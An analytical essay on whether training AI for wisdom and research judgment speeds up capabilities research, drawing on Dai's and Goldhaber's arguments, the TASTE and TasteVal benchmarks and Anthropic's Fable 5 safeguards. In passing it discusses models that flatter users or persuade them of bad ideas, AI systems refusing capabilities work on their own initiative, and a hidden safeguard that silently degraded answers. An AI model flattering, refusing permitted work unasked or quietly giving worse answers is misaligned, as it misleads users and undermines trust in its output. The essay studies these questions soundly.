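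Delaney writes about trust and doesn't discuss spillover, but the comparison with AlphaGo suggests a tradeoff between making a model's judgment easy to check and keeping it from helping capabilities research. Trained intuition tends not to transfer between domains. AlphaGo's sense of a good move is useless in chess, and a model with sound intuitions about arms races might have none about data filtering. Careful step-by-step reasoning is easier for people to check, but it is also more general, so it would help capabilities research more. Longer reasoning has a weak effect on prediction, so this tradeoff looks mild for now.

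### Learning from little feedback

The training methods needed to produce wisdom could also advance capabilities. In a comment on Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Dai points out that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. They compensate with enormous amounts of data, so they excel at games, mathematics and coding but lag in philosophy and long-term strategy, where examples are scarce and feedback is slow. To get good judgment in those fields, developers might have to build systems that learn as efficiently as people do. That would be a major advance in capabilities, and Dai asks how anyone could keep it from arriving before alignment researchers are ready.

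Frontier capabilities research offers few examples to learn from, because a company does only a few very large training runs. A method that let a model become wise from a thousand careful human judgments might also let it learn research taste from a few dozen large runs, which current methods can't do.

In reply, Goldhaber agreed that changing how efficiently models learn was one route to better judgment, but named two others. Developers could pay for large collections of carefully judged examples of reasoning about vague questions, or build systems around existing models, such as structured debates, that improve their reasoning. Neither requires a better learning algorithm, so both should have less spillover into capabilities. Some would remain, because a debate about whether a policy is wise needs only small changes to become a debate about which experiment to run.

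Dai once proposed raising the number of human geniuses before anyone built advanced AI. A commenter on Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) replied that a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on everything, including capabilities and alignment, and so would reach the same place sooner. The same argument applies to any training that improves thinking in general.

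One possible answer is that thinking limits progress in some fields more than in others. Dai noted in another thread that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science and technology, because scientists, unlike philosophers, have to wait for experiments. Suppose capabilities researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results. If AI doubles the speed of thought, they work 1.33 times as fast, while people who only need to think work twice as fast.

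But that calculation holds the number of experiments fixed, and better research taste reduces that number. A team that needs half as many runs spends half as long waiting for results. Faster thinking has limited spillover for the reason Dai gives, but better thinking can shorten the wait.

Dai also doubts that AI will help philosophy this much in practice. AI systems may get better at producing plausible arguments, and at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good, before they get better at finding the truth. Philosophy and strategy could then regress while capabilities research, where experiments expose bad ideas, advanced. In that case, a training method that rewarded the appearance of wisdom would produce spillover with no offsetting benefit.

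### Strategy as the more double-edged skill

In the same post about the race to build friendly AI, Dai concludes that people are as bad at strategy as they are at philosophy, and that better strategic judgment in AI systems might matter even more. He adds that it is "clearly even more of a double-edged blade than AI philosophical competence". He doesn't explain why, but his *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests a reason. High-level strategy is continuous with low-level and mid-level strategy, which are easier to train. Deciding what a research group should do over the next year, with limited chips and several rivals, is a mid-level strategic problem. Training a model to advise governments on the arrival of advanced AI may well improve its advice on that problem too.

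Better strategy would also help an AI system achieve its aims if they conflict with people's. This danger doesn't depend on the pace of research, so strategy would still be somewhat more double-edged even if spillover were zero.

Dai's distinction between grand and operational strategy is a partial reply. Grand strategy concerns the highest-level questions, such as whether to race at all, and operational strategy concerns how to accomplish a concrete task. Dai expects companies to train models in operational strategy anyway and to neglect grand strategy. If he is right, work on grand strategy would add little to what companies already have, as long as it taught models something specific about large decisions and didn't just make them better planners.

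He also explains why grand strategy might be worth some spillover into capabilities. People who are bad at philosophy but good at strategy can recognize that there may be dangers they don't understand, and slow down. Those who are good at philosophy but bad at strategy may avoid philosophical mistakes and still make terrible decisions. He thinks improving people's own strategic thinking would be safer, but sees no obvious way to do it.

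### Whether good judgment would arrive anyway

Even if wisdom overlaps heavily with research taste, advancing wisdom would do little harm if AI systems were about to acquire that taste anyway. Anthropic thinks this may happen, because every ability it can measure, including the vaguer ones, has followed the same upward curve. For example, it reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to train for research judgment directly, and they have far more data and compute than anyone working on wisdom.

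How much the spillover matters depends on whether taste keeps improving by itself. In the TasteVal trend, the compute multiplier doubles about every three months. If wisdom training raised the multiplier by 10%, the model would, as a rough estimate, be only about twelve days ahead of the trend. But if the trend stopped, the 10% would become a lasting advantage. If all capabilities research then became 10% faster, dangerous capability that had been five years away would arrive about five and a half months early.

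That trend covers only experimental taste on scored tasks. Scores on judging research proposals show no clear improvement, and the habits of a good philosopher are most likely to help with choosing problems. The counterfactual argument is therefore strongest for experimental taste, which wisdom work would hardly affect, and weakest for choosing problems, which it might improve. Anthropic also considers it possible, though unlikely, that more compute and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher. If so, a method from wisdom research that supplied this judgment would remove an obstacle to capabilities research.

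The argument also applies to the benefits of wisdom work, because if good judgment arrives with general ability, safety researchers will get it too and the work will gain them little. The claim that wisdom work is valuable and has no spillover assumes that companies will supply research taste by default but not wisdom. Dai's view that models are especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy supports this assumption, since those fields lack the easily obtained feedback that companies rely on.

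Goldhaber thinks strategic skill will mostly improve with general ability, but trustworthy advice won't, because it takes deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. If so, much of the wisdom work that wouldn't happen by default is giving people good grounds to trust AI advice. This part should speed up capabilities research less than any other wisdom work, because auditing a model's honesty does very little to improve its choice of experiments.

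### Whether wiser systems would slow down

Dai hopes that strategically competent AI systems would recognize that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, is too dangerous while nobody is good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They could then help people agree on a pause. If this worked, some spillover into capabilities research would hardly matter, because nobody would be using it to build dangerous systems.

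Goldhaber sets out the conditions more fully in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. People have to rely on AI advisers, the advisers have to deserve that trust by having sound methods for finding the truth, and different advisers have to share enough of those methods that people can trust one another's advisers. Such advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if it is dangerous but not otherwise, and people could coordinate around the warning. The argument is therefore less one-sided than a plan to train models to oppose AI research.

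Goldhaber also describes how it could fail. Developers have a motive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Models that try to please will tell people what they want to hear. Different groups may listen to different models, so that the cautious groups stop while the others race ahead.

The last problem can be serious even when the advice is good. Suppose a pause holds only if all five leading companies join it, and each has an independent 80% chance of following the advice. All five then join 33% of the time, or 77% if better advice raises each company's chance to 95%. Wisdom helps a lot here because the companies mainly need to understand the danger. It helps much less if one of them would gain by racing regardless of what the others did.

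Several critics think the real obstacles are poor coordination and bad incentives. A commenter on Dai's proposal observed that many people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. In the thread on neglected problems, another argued that a company leader who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors, lose the job or fall behind competitors. Many founders and early employees of AI companies started out worried about safety, and now their companies are racing. Someone else replied that the leaders don't want to die either and would accept a solution to loss of control if given one. But accepting a finished solution would require no sacrifice from them, unlike a pause, which would require a large one.

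A commenter who criticized Dai's plan for more geniuses made a similar point about individuals, saying that in their experience intelligence has little to do with whether people understand the risks of AI and act on them. This mildly supports separability, since it suggests that good judgment about large risks differs from research ability. But it also means that making systems generally smarter won't produce restraint, so developers would have to aim for it.

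Dai rejects the idea that AI systems should decline to do capabilities research on their own initiative, partly because companies could easily train such behavior away. Companies can instead restrict use themselves. Anthropic said it added new measures to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because recent models can speed up their own development (quoted in Willison 2026). The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that a company that wants a slowdown should stop its own staff from using its best model, because otherwise it will pull further ahead.

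No experiment has shown that wiser models give more cautious advice about AI development, or that anyone would follow it. The record of human experts suggests that understanding a danger often isn't enough to bring restraint. Wisdom is more likely to help when the main obstacle is a shared misunderstanding than when it is money or rivalry.

### A worked example

Suppose safety researchers need ten more years at today's pace to make very capable AI safe, and dangerous capability is five years away. If work on wisdom doubles the pace of safety research, safety will be ready in five years. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much the same work speeds up capabilities research. With full spillover, the pace of capabilities research also doubles. With half spillover, it rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, because two such increases make one doubling.

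| Case | Safety ready | Dangerous capability arrives | Gap | Ratio of the two times | Safety work done when capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wisdom work | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2 | 50% |
| No spillover | 5 years | 5 years | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Half spillover | 5 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 | 71% |
| Full spillover | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 | 50% |

If people can pause capabilities research, the gap matters most, because it is how long the pause would need to last. Wisdom work shortens the gap in every row. Even with full spillover, a pause of two and a half years would be enough instead of five, though it would have to begin two and a half years sooner. But this measure is very easy to do well on, because once safety is five years away, the gap can't exceed five years even if dangerous capability arrives tomorrow.

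The ratio is a better guide when nobody is going to pause, since it determines how much of the safety work is finished before dangerous capability arrives. With full (100%) spillover, researchers finish half of it by then, the same share as without any wisdom work. This matches the commenter's scenario, in which more geniuses only get the world to the same place sooner. The share rises if spillover is below 100% and falls if it is above, which could happen if the new judgment helped scored research more than the unscored parts of safety.

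Partial progress may be worth little, however, if safety works only when it is complete. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that even small speed-ups can be crucial when they change whether the risk or the protection comes first. With no spillover, safety and capability arrive together, so a slightly larger gain would put safety ahead. With half spillover, safety research would have to move four times as fast for the two to arrive together, in two and a half years, and with full spillover safety never catches up.

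Calendar time matters for institutions that don't speed up when research does. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic says it wants the world to have the option to slow down so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. Suppose governments need four years to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors. Without wisdom work, they finish a year before the deadline. With half spillover they finish about six months late, and with full spillover eighteen months late. They miss the deadline whenever capabilities research speeds up by more than 25%, which is about a third of full spillover. If AI advice also made governments 13% faster, they would just meet the deadline in the half-spillover case.

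Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about wisdom work. One who expects a pause could support it in every row, while one who is counting on a treaty might oppose it at half spillover.

The example also leaves out what would have happened anyway. Suppose companies would double the pace of capabilities research a year from now by their own methods. Dangerous capability would then arrive in three years without any wisdom work, and full spillover would bring it forward by only six months. If the companies' methods also doubled the pace of safety research, safety would be ready in five and a half years instead of ten, and wisdom work would bring that forward by only six months too.

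A pause in AI development could make up for the time lost to faster capabilities research. With half spillover, the loss is about a year and a half, so wisdom work would have to raise the chance of a five-year pause by about 30 percentage points to break even on expected calendar time. Full spillover would require an increase of 50 points. Those are large effects to expect from better advice alone, but the required increase is much smaller when there is little spillover. If capabilities research sped up by 10%, the loss would be less than six months, which an increase of nine points would offset.

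## Ways to limit the spillover and how it could be measured

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues announced TASTE, a test of whether models can judge safety proposals. A reader objected that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could train its models to do well on. Two of TASTE's three creators work at Anthropic and the third built it in the company's fellowship program, so Anthropic wouldn't need to get the test from outside.

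One of the creators replied that the reader had conflated whether research has a score with whether it is about safety or capabilities. Scored benchmarks are easier to build, so companies will train on them whatever safety researchers do. TASTE covers judgment that has no score, and it is unclear how much training on one such benchmark improves a model on others. If gains carried over easily, the creator argued, today's models would already be much better.

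The creator also conceded that a company would probably use TASTE by trying several training methods and keeping whichever scored best. With many unscored benchmarks, the company could identify methods whose gains extend to benchmarks it had held back, and those methods would improve taste in general. The creator also acknowledged that TASTE's labeling method, in which researchers discuss their scores and report their confidence, would work for capabilities proposals. The creator expects safety researchers to use this method more, and thinks capabilities researchers might have found it anyway.

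### Which of these points have evidence

The claim about scored taste has the most evidence. Models' compute multiplier on TasteVal has been doubling about every three months, and several groups have already trained models on logged results. But the claim helps TASTE less than it seems to. If companies can get scored taste without help, the taste they still lack is unscored, and a good benchmark for that would be worth more to them than another benchmark for scored taste.

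The claim about poor carry-over is inferred from how good today's models are, but their performance has another possible explanation. Few unscored benchmarks exist, so perhaps hardly anyone has tried. The transfer results suggest that some taste does carry over, since the judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also got better at predicting conference reviews. But scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have climbed steadily while scores on TASTE show no clear trend, so progress on one unscored test need not appear on another.

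TASTE is too small to be very useful as an optimization target. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a standard error of about five points. If a company tried twenty equally good training methods, the highest-scoring one would be almost ten points above their average by luck, and the company would gain nothing by adopting it. However, averaging over twenty benchmarks of this size would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, and a method that raised the score on each by four points would usually stand out. A collection of benchmarks could therefore be useful for selecting for general taste, even if each benchmark were harmless by itself.

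The labeling method isn't specific to safety. A company could start now by having its own researchers discuss and rescore proposals for new architectures, which would take only their time. Nobody has data on whether safety or capabilities researchers will use the method more. The critic's objection to the method is therefore correct, but the conclusion about the benchmark is hasty.

### Choosing what to train on

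Developers who want wiser models could pick training questions that have little to do with machine learning, using the arguments in the Conceptual Reasoning Index as one template. They could train on questions about whether inspectors could verify a treaty, or how to weigh harms to future people, and leave out anything about training runs. If taste is mostly learned one field at a time, little of the improved judgment should help anyone choose experiments.

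Good labels for such questions take a long time to make. Cooper and colleagues' raters spent seven or eight hours discussing about 50 arguments, and at that rate a training set of 5,000 arguments would take 700 to 800 hours. If many systems learn from the same few raters, they will share those raters' blind spots and won't catch each other's mistakes.

The larger weakness is that this training leaves out experimental alignment research, where the overlap with capabilities is greatest. Raters usually give a proposal one overall score, which combines how much the result would matter for safety with whether the experiment would work. It might help a little if raters scored the two separately and developers trained only on the first, since the second judgment is nearly the same for a capabilities experiment. The model would then be a worse research assistant, because someone else would have to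 judge feasibility. Nobody has tested whether a model can learn one judgment without also learning the other.

### Tools for people instead of autonomous researchers

Dai said that strategic skill in AI systems could do both good and harm. One reader replied that developers could avoid some of the tradeoff by building tools that improve the strategic judgment of people and groups. A tool might forecast the effects of a policy, find the assumption on which two sides disagree, or list what a plan has left out. People still make the decisions, at human speed, so an automated laboratory can't use the tool to choose a thousand experiments overnight.

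The drawback is that such tools help only people who use them. Leaders may not think to ask the important question, and they may have no good reason to trust the answer.

These tools could also spill over sooner than autonomous researchers would. People still set research directions at Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything that improves their judgment improves the choices that AI systems can't yet make well. A tool that helps a committee drafting a treaty notice a bad assumption would also help one allocating GPUs. Developers could reduce this spillover by designing tools for groups whose members want different things. Governments negotiating a pause need help finding terms that rivals can accept and verify, whereas members of a research team mostly agree on their goal.

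### Keeping benchmarks and data private

Baig and colleagues share TASTE with safety researchers who apply for it, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the TasteVal tasks secret. Zhong and colleagues instead released IdeaTaste as an open leaderboard, which they update as new papers appear. Restricting access keeps test questions out of training data and makes it harder for outsiders to optimize models for the benchmark. It also makes errors harder to find, which matters for a benchmark where one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences.

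Keeping labels secret does little to limit the spillover when others can rebuild them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labeled them with reviewers' soundness scores. A company could do the same with other conferences. Restricting access works better for labels that others can't reconstruct, such as new expert preferences or a company's own experiment logs.

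Restricting TASTE raises a harder problem, because the benchmark improves safety research only if an AI company uses it to decide which training methods to keep, and the critic fears that same use. An outside evaluator could hold the pairs and test a company's models a few times a year. It would have to report coarse results, because a company that received exact scores could change one answer at a time and recover all 92 labels from fewer than a hundred scores.

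### Limits on what released models will do

Anthropic has tried limiting how much its models help other AI developers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, came out on June 9 and described new safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use. The safeguards target work on frontier language models, including building pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chips. Anthropic was worried about speeding up developers whose own safeguards might be weaker, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but developers could ignore the terms.

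At first the safeguards were invisible. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers worse by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying light extra training. Willison (2026) preserved the original text in *Quoting Jeremy Howard* and a companion post. In that text, Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

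Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* collects several responses. Lambert called the policy "appalling" and wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is misaligned. Others feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, complained that Anthropic had not clearly said what counts as frontier development. Ready trains small models for a travel app, using techniques that only AI laboratories used five years ago. If Claude gave bad advice about one of them, Ready couldn't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or a hidden policy.

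Anthropic backed down within two days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologized. It would now openly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, thinks the company has legitimate reasons to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable, even if some are commercial, and that the mistake was hiding the safeguard.

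The reversal also matters for measuring spillover. A tester can count visible refusals and set them aside, but a model that silently got worse at machine learning questions would seem to have poor research taste.

The restriction is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers every Fable model up to Fable 5.2 and lists training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips as examples. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the safeguard. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model produces no output, on the grounds that false alarms in this category are rare.

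None of these examples involves research taste. A rival who asks Fable which data filter to test next, or whether a result is just noise, is not asking it to build training infrastructure. Even if the safeguard caught such questions, they would go to Opus 5, which chose experiments about as efficiently as the best human expert on four TasteVal tasks. The policy may slow rivals' engineering but probably does little to stop them from benefiting from Claude's judgment. Extending it to advice on experiments would be difficult because students and safety researchers ask the same questions as a rival's staff.

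The safeguards also leave Anthropic's own research untouched. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown himself, thinks a company that does should bar its own staff from using its best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it, so that by definition the frontier would stop moving. But rivals with access to the best model would catch up faster, and one of them would eventually pass the leader and move the frontier. The ban would then fall on the new leader, and the others would start to catch up again. This might be slower than the present race, and it would spread power more evenly, but the frontier would still advance.

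### Giving safety more of the labor and compute

If taste turns out to be general, a company can still decide what to use it on. Anthropic apparently used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July. Suppose a company starts from that share, and work on wisdom then makes every experiment 20% more productive, whatever its purpose. The company could cancel even this complete spillover by cutting capabilities research from 94 units of compute to about 78, which would keep it at its old pace. Giving the rest to safety would raise safety's share from 6 units to about 22, and with the 20% gain its effective compute would rise more than fourfold.

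The company gives up all the extra speed it could have had, and a rival that adopted the same training method without moving any compute would pull ahead by 20%. Safety research might also be unable to use the compute well, because people have to choose its problems and judge much of its output. If AI systems produce four times as much work for them to judge, some of it may be more persuasive without being better.

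Even if companies reported how they divide their compute, outsiders would also have trouble checking the reports, because each company decides for itself what counts as safety. For example, research on getting models to follow instructions reliably makes them safer but also helps them sell.

### Differential development in an international project

Governments could impose a similar division by law. Most proposals for an international AI project would bring all frontier training above some compute threshold under the project's control, which would hold back helpful abilities along with dangerous ones. One unfinished proposal would restrict a training run only if it exceeded the threshold and aimed at a system that could do AI research, design chips or help produce something catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. Companies could keep training other large models. Governments would also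 fund abilities that help society handle the risks, such as forecasting, through grants, prizes and promises to buy the finished systems. The proposal suggests the name "artificial wisdom" for these abilities, and the goal is for them to reach superhuman performance before more dangerous systems arrive.

Enforcement looks manageable at first because few companies can afford training runs of that size. The project could audit models periodically during training and place supervisors inside the companies. Companies would have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban, since they could still profit from everything the rule allows. Supporters compare the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud in advance.

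The threshold would need constant revision. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes a run of the threshold size today will take a tenth of that compute in about two years. A more basic problem is that the rule depends on the developer's aim, while models have been getting better at choosing experiments as their general ability has risen. A large model trained only to give governments good advice would probably acquire some experimental taste too. Auditors would need to know how much was too much. They would also need to know whether the advisory training had added to it, which nobody can determine yet.

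### An experiment that would measure spillover

Researchers could get a first measure of the spillover by training matched copies of one model. The *safety copy* learns from researchers' preferences between pairs of safety proposals. The *control copy* trains on the same pairs with the preferences shuffled, so it gets the same technical material but can't learn which proposals are better. The *capabilities copy* learns from an equal number of preferences between capabilities proposals. Researchers would keep the rest of the training the same and train each copy several times to average out chance differences.

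All the copies then take three tests, which consist of new safety proposals, capabilities proposals, and capabilities tasks with a score. For either capabilities test, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the scores of the safety, control and capabilities copies. The spillover ratio is

*s* = (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*)

If the control copy scores 55, the safety copy 58 and the capabilities copy 65, then *s* is 3/10, so training on safety preferences improved capabilities judgment 30% as much as training on capabilities preferences did. A similar calculation for the citation study by Tong and colleagues gives about 0.4 for a model trained on computer science and tested on physics. *s* should be close to 0 if the two kinds of judgment are separable, and close to 1 if there is only one general kind of taste.

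| Safety copy on new safety proposals | On capabilities proposals | On scored capabilities tasks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than control | No better | No better | Evidence for separability |
| Better than control | Better | No better | Judgment of proposals carries over, but experimental taste doesn't |
| Better than control | No better | Better | General habits of reasoning may carry over, but judgment of proposals doesn't |
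| Better than control | Better | Better | Evidence against separability |
| No better | Any result | Any result | The training failed, so the test says little about separability |

"No better" has to mean that the experiment has ruled out a gain large enough to matter, such as an *s* above 0.2, and the researchers should set that threshold in advance. Otherwise a small, noisy experiment would seem to support separability.

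The safety copy could also improve without gaining better research judgment. Models lose points on TASTE by rewarding proposals that closely answer their question. A copy that only learned to stop doing this would score higher on safety proposals and might gain nothing elsewhere, which would look like separability. It could also learn the tastes of one prolific rater. The test therefore needs proposals that were written for different questions than the training proposals and rated by different people.

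### Why noisy labels and few tasks make it hard

Errors in the labels make any real improvement look smaller. By the earlier estimate, each researcher picks the better of two TASTE proposals about 87% of the time. If training made the safety copy right on ten more pairs in every hundred, its measured score would rise by only about seven percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 700 pairs, rather than the 92 that Baig and colleagues have. About 430 would be enough if the two copies gave different answers on only 30% of the pairs.

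More labels would fix this and would take a manageable amount of rater time. At ten minutes per rating, having four raters label all 135 proposals in TASTE comes to 90 hours. At the same rate, 700 pairs would take around 700 hours, plus any time needed for the training data. For the capabilities side, Ho and colleagues' 1,099 existing proposals would make 549 separate pairs, enough to detect a difference of about eight points. However, their labels measure only whether a proposal is sound, not whether it is worth pursuing.

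Scored tasks have reliable answers, but there are far too few of them. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal runs from 1.15 to 4.37. If the multipliers of the safety and control copies were each that uncertain, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between them only if it were nearly fourfold or larger. Both copies would attempt the same tasks, which cancels some of the noise. If that halved the uncertainty, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would still be about twofold, as much as the best models gain in three months. Detecting a 10% gain would take about 400 tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight, spending around thirty hours on each.

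The easiest way around this is to test prediction first. Wen and colleagues had 1,585 pairs of methods with known results, enough to detect a difference of about five points, and a model can judge them all without running an experiment. Predicting results is only part of experimental taste, so TasteVal would still be useful for checking whether a large gain in prediction led to better choices. IdeaTaste could provide another check because it compares proposals with papers published after the literature the models were given. But a recently trained model could have seen some of those papers, and a match shows only that its proposal resembles other researchers' work.

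Researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improve, because a spillover ratio near zero today could rise with the next generation. GPT-4.1 gained much more than GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same training on past results, and the TASTE creator expects taste to generalize better in future. Researchers should also agree before the first run on who will see the results, because AI companies that saw a high ratio would learn that training on safety preferences can improve their capabilities research.
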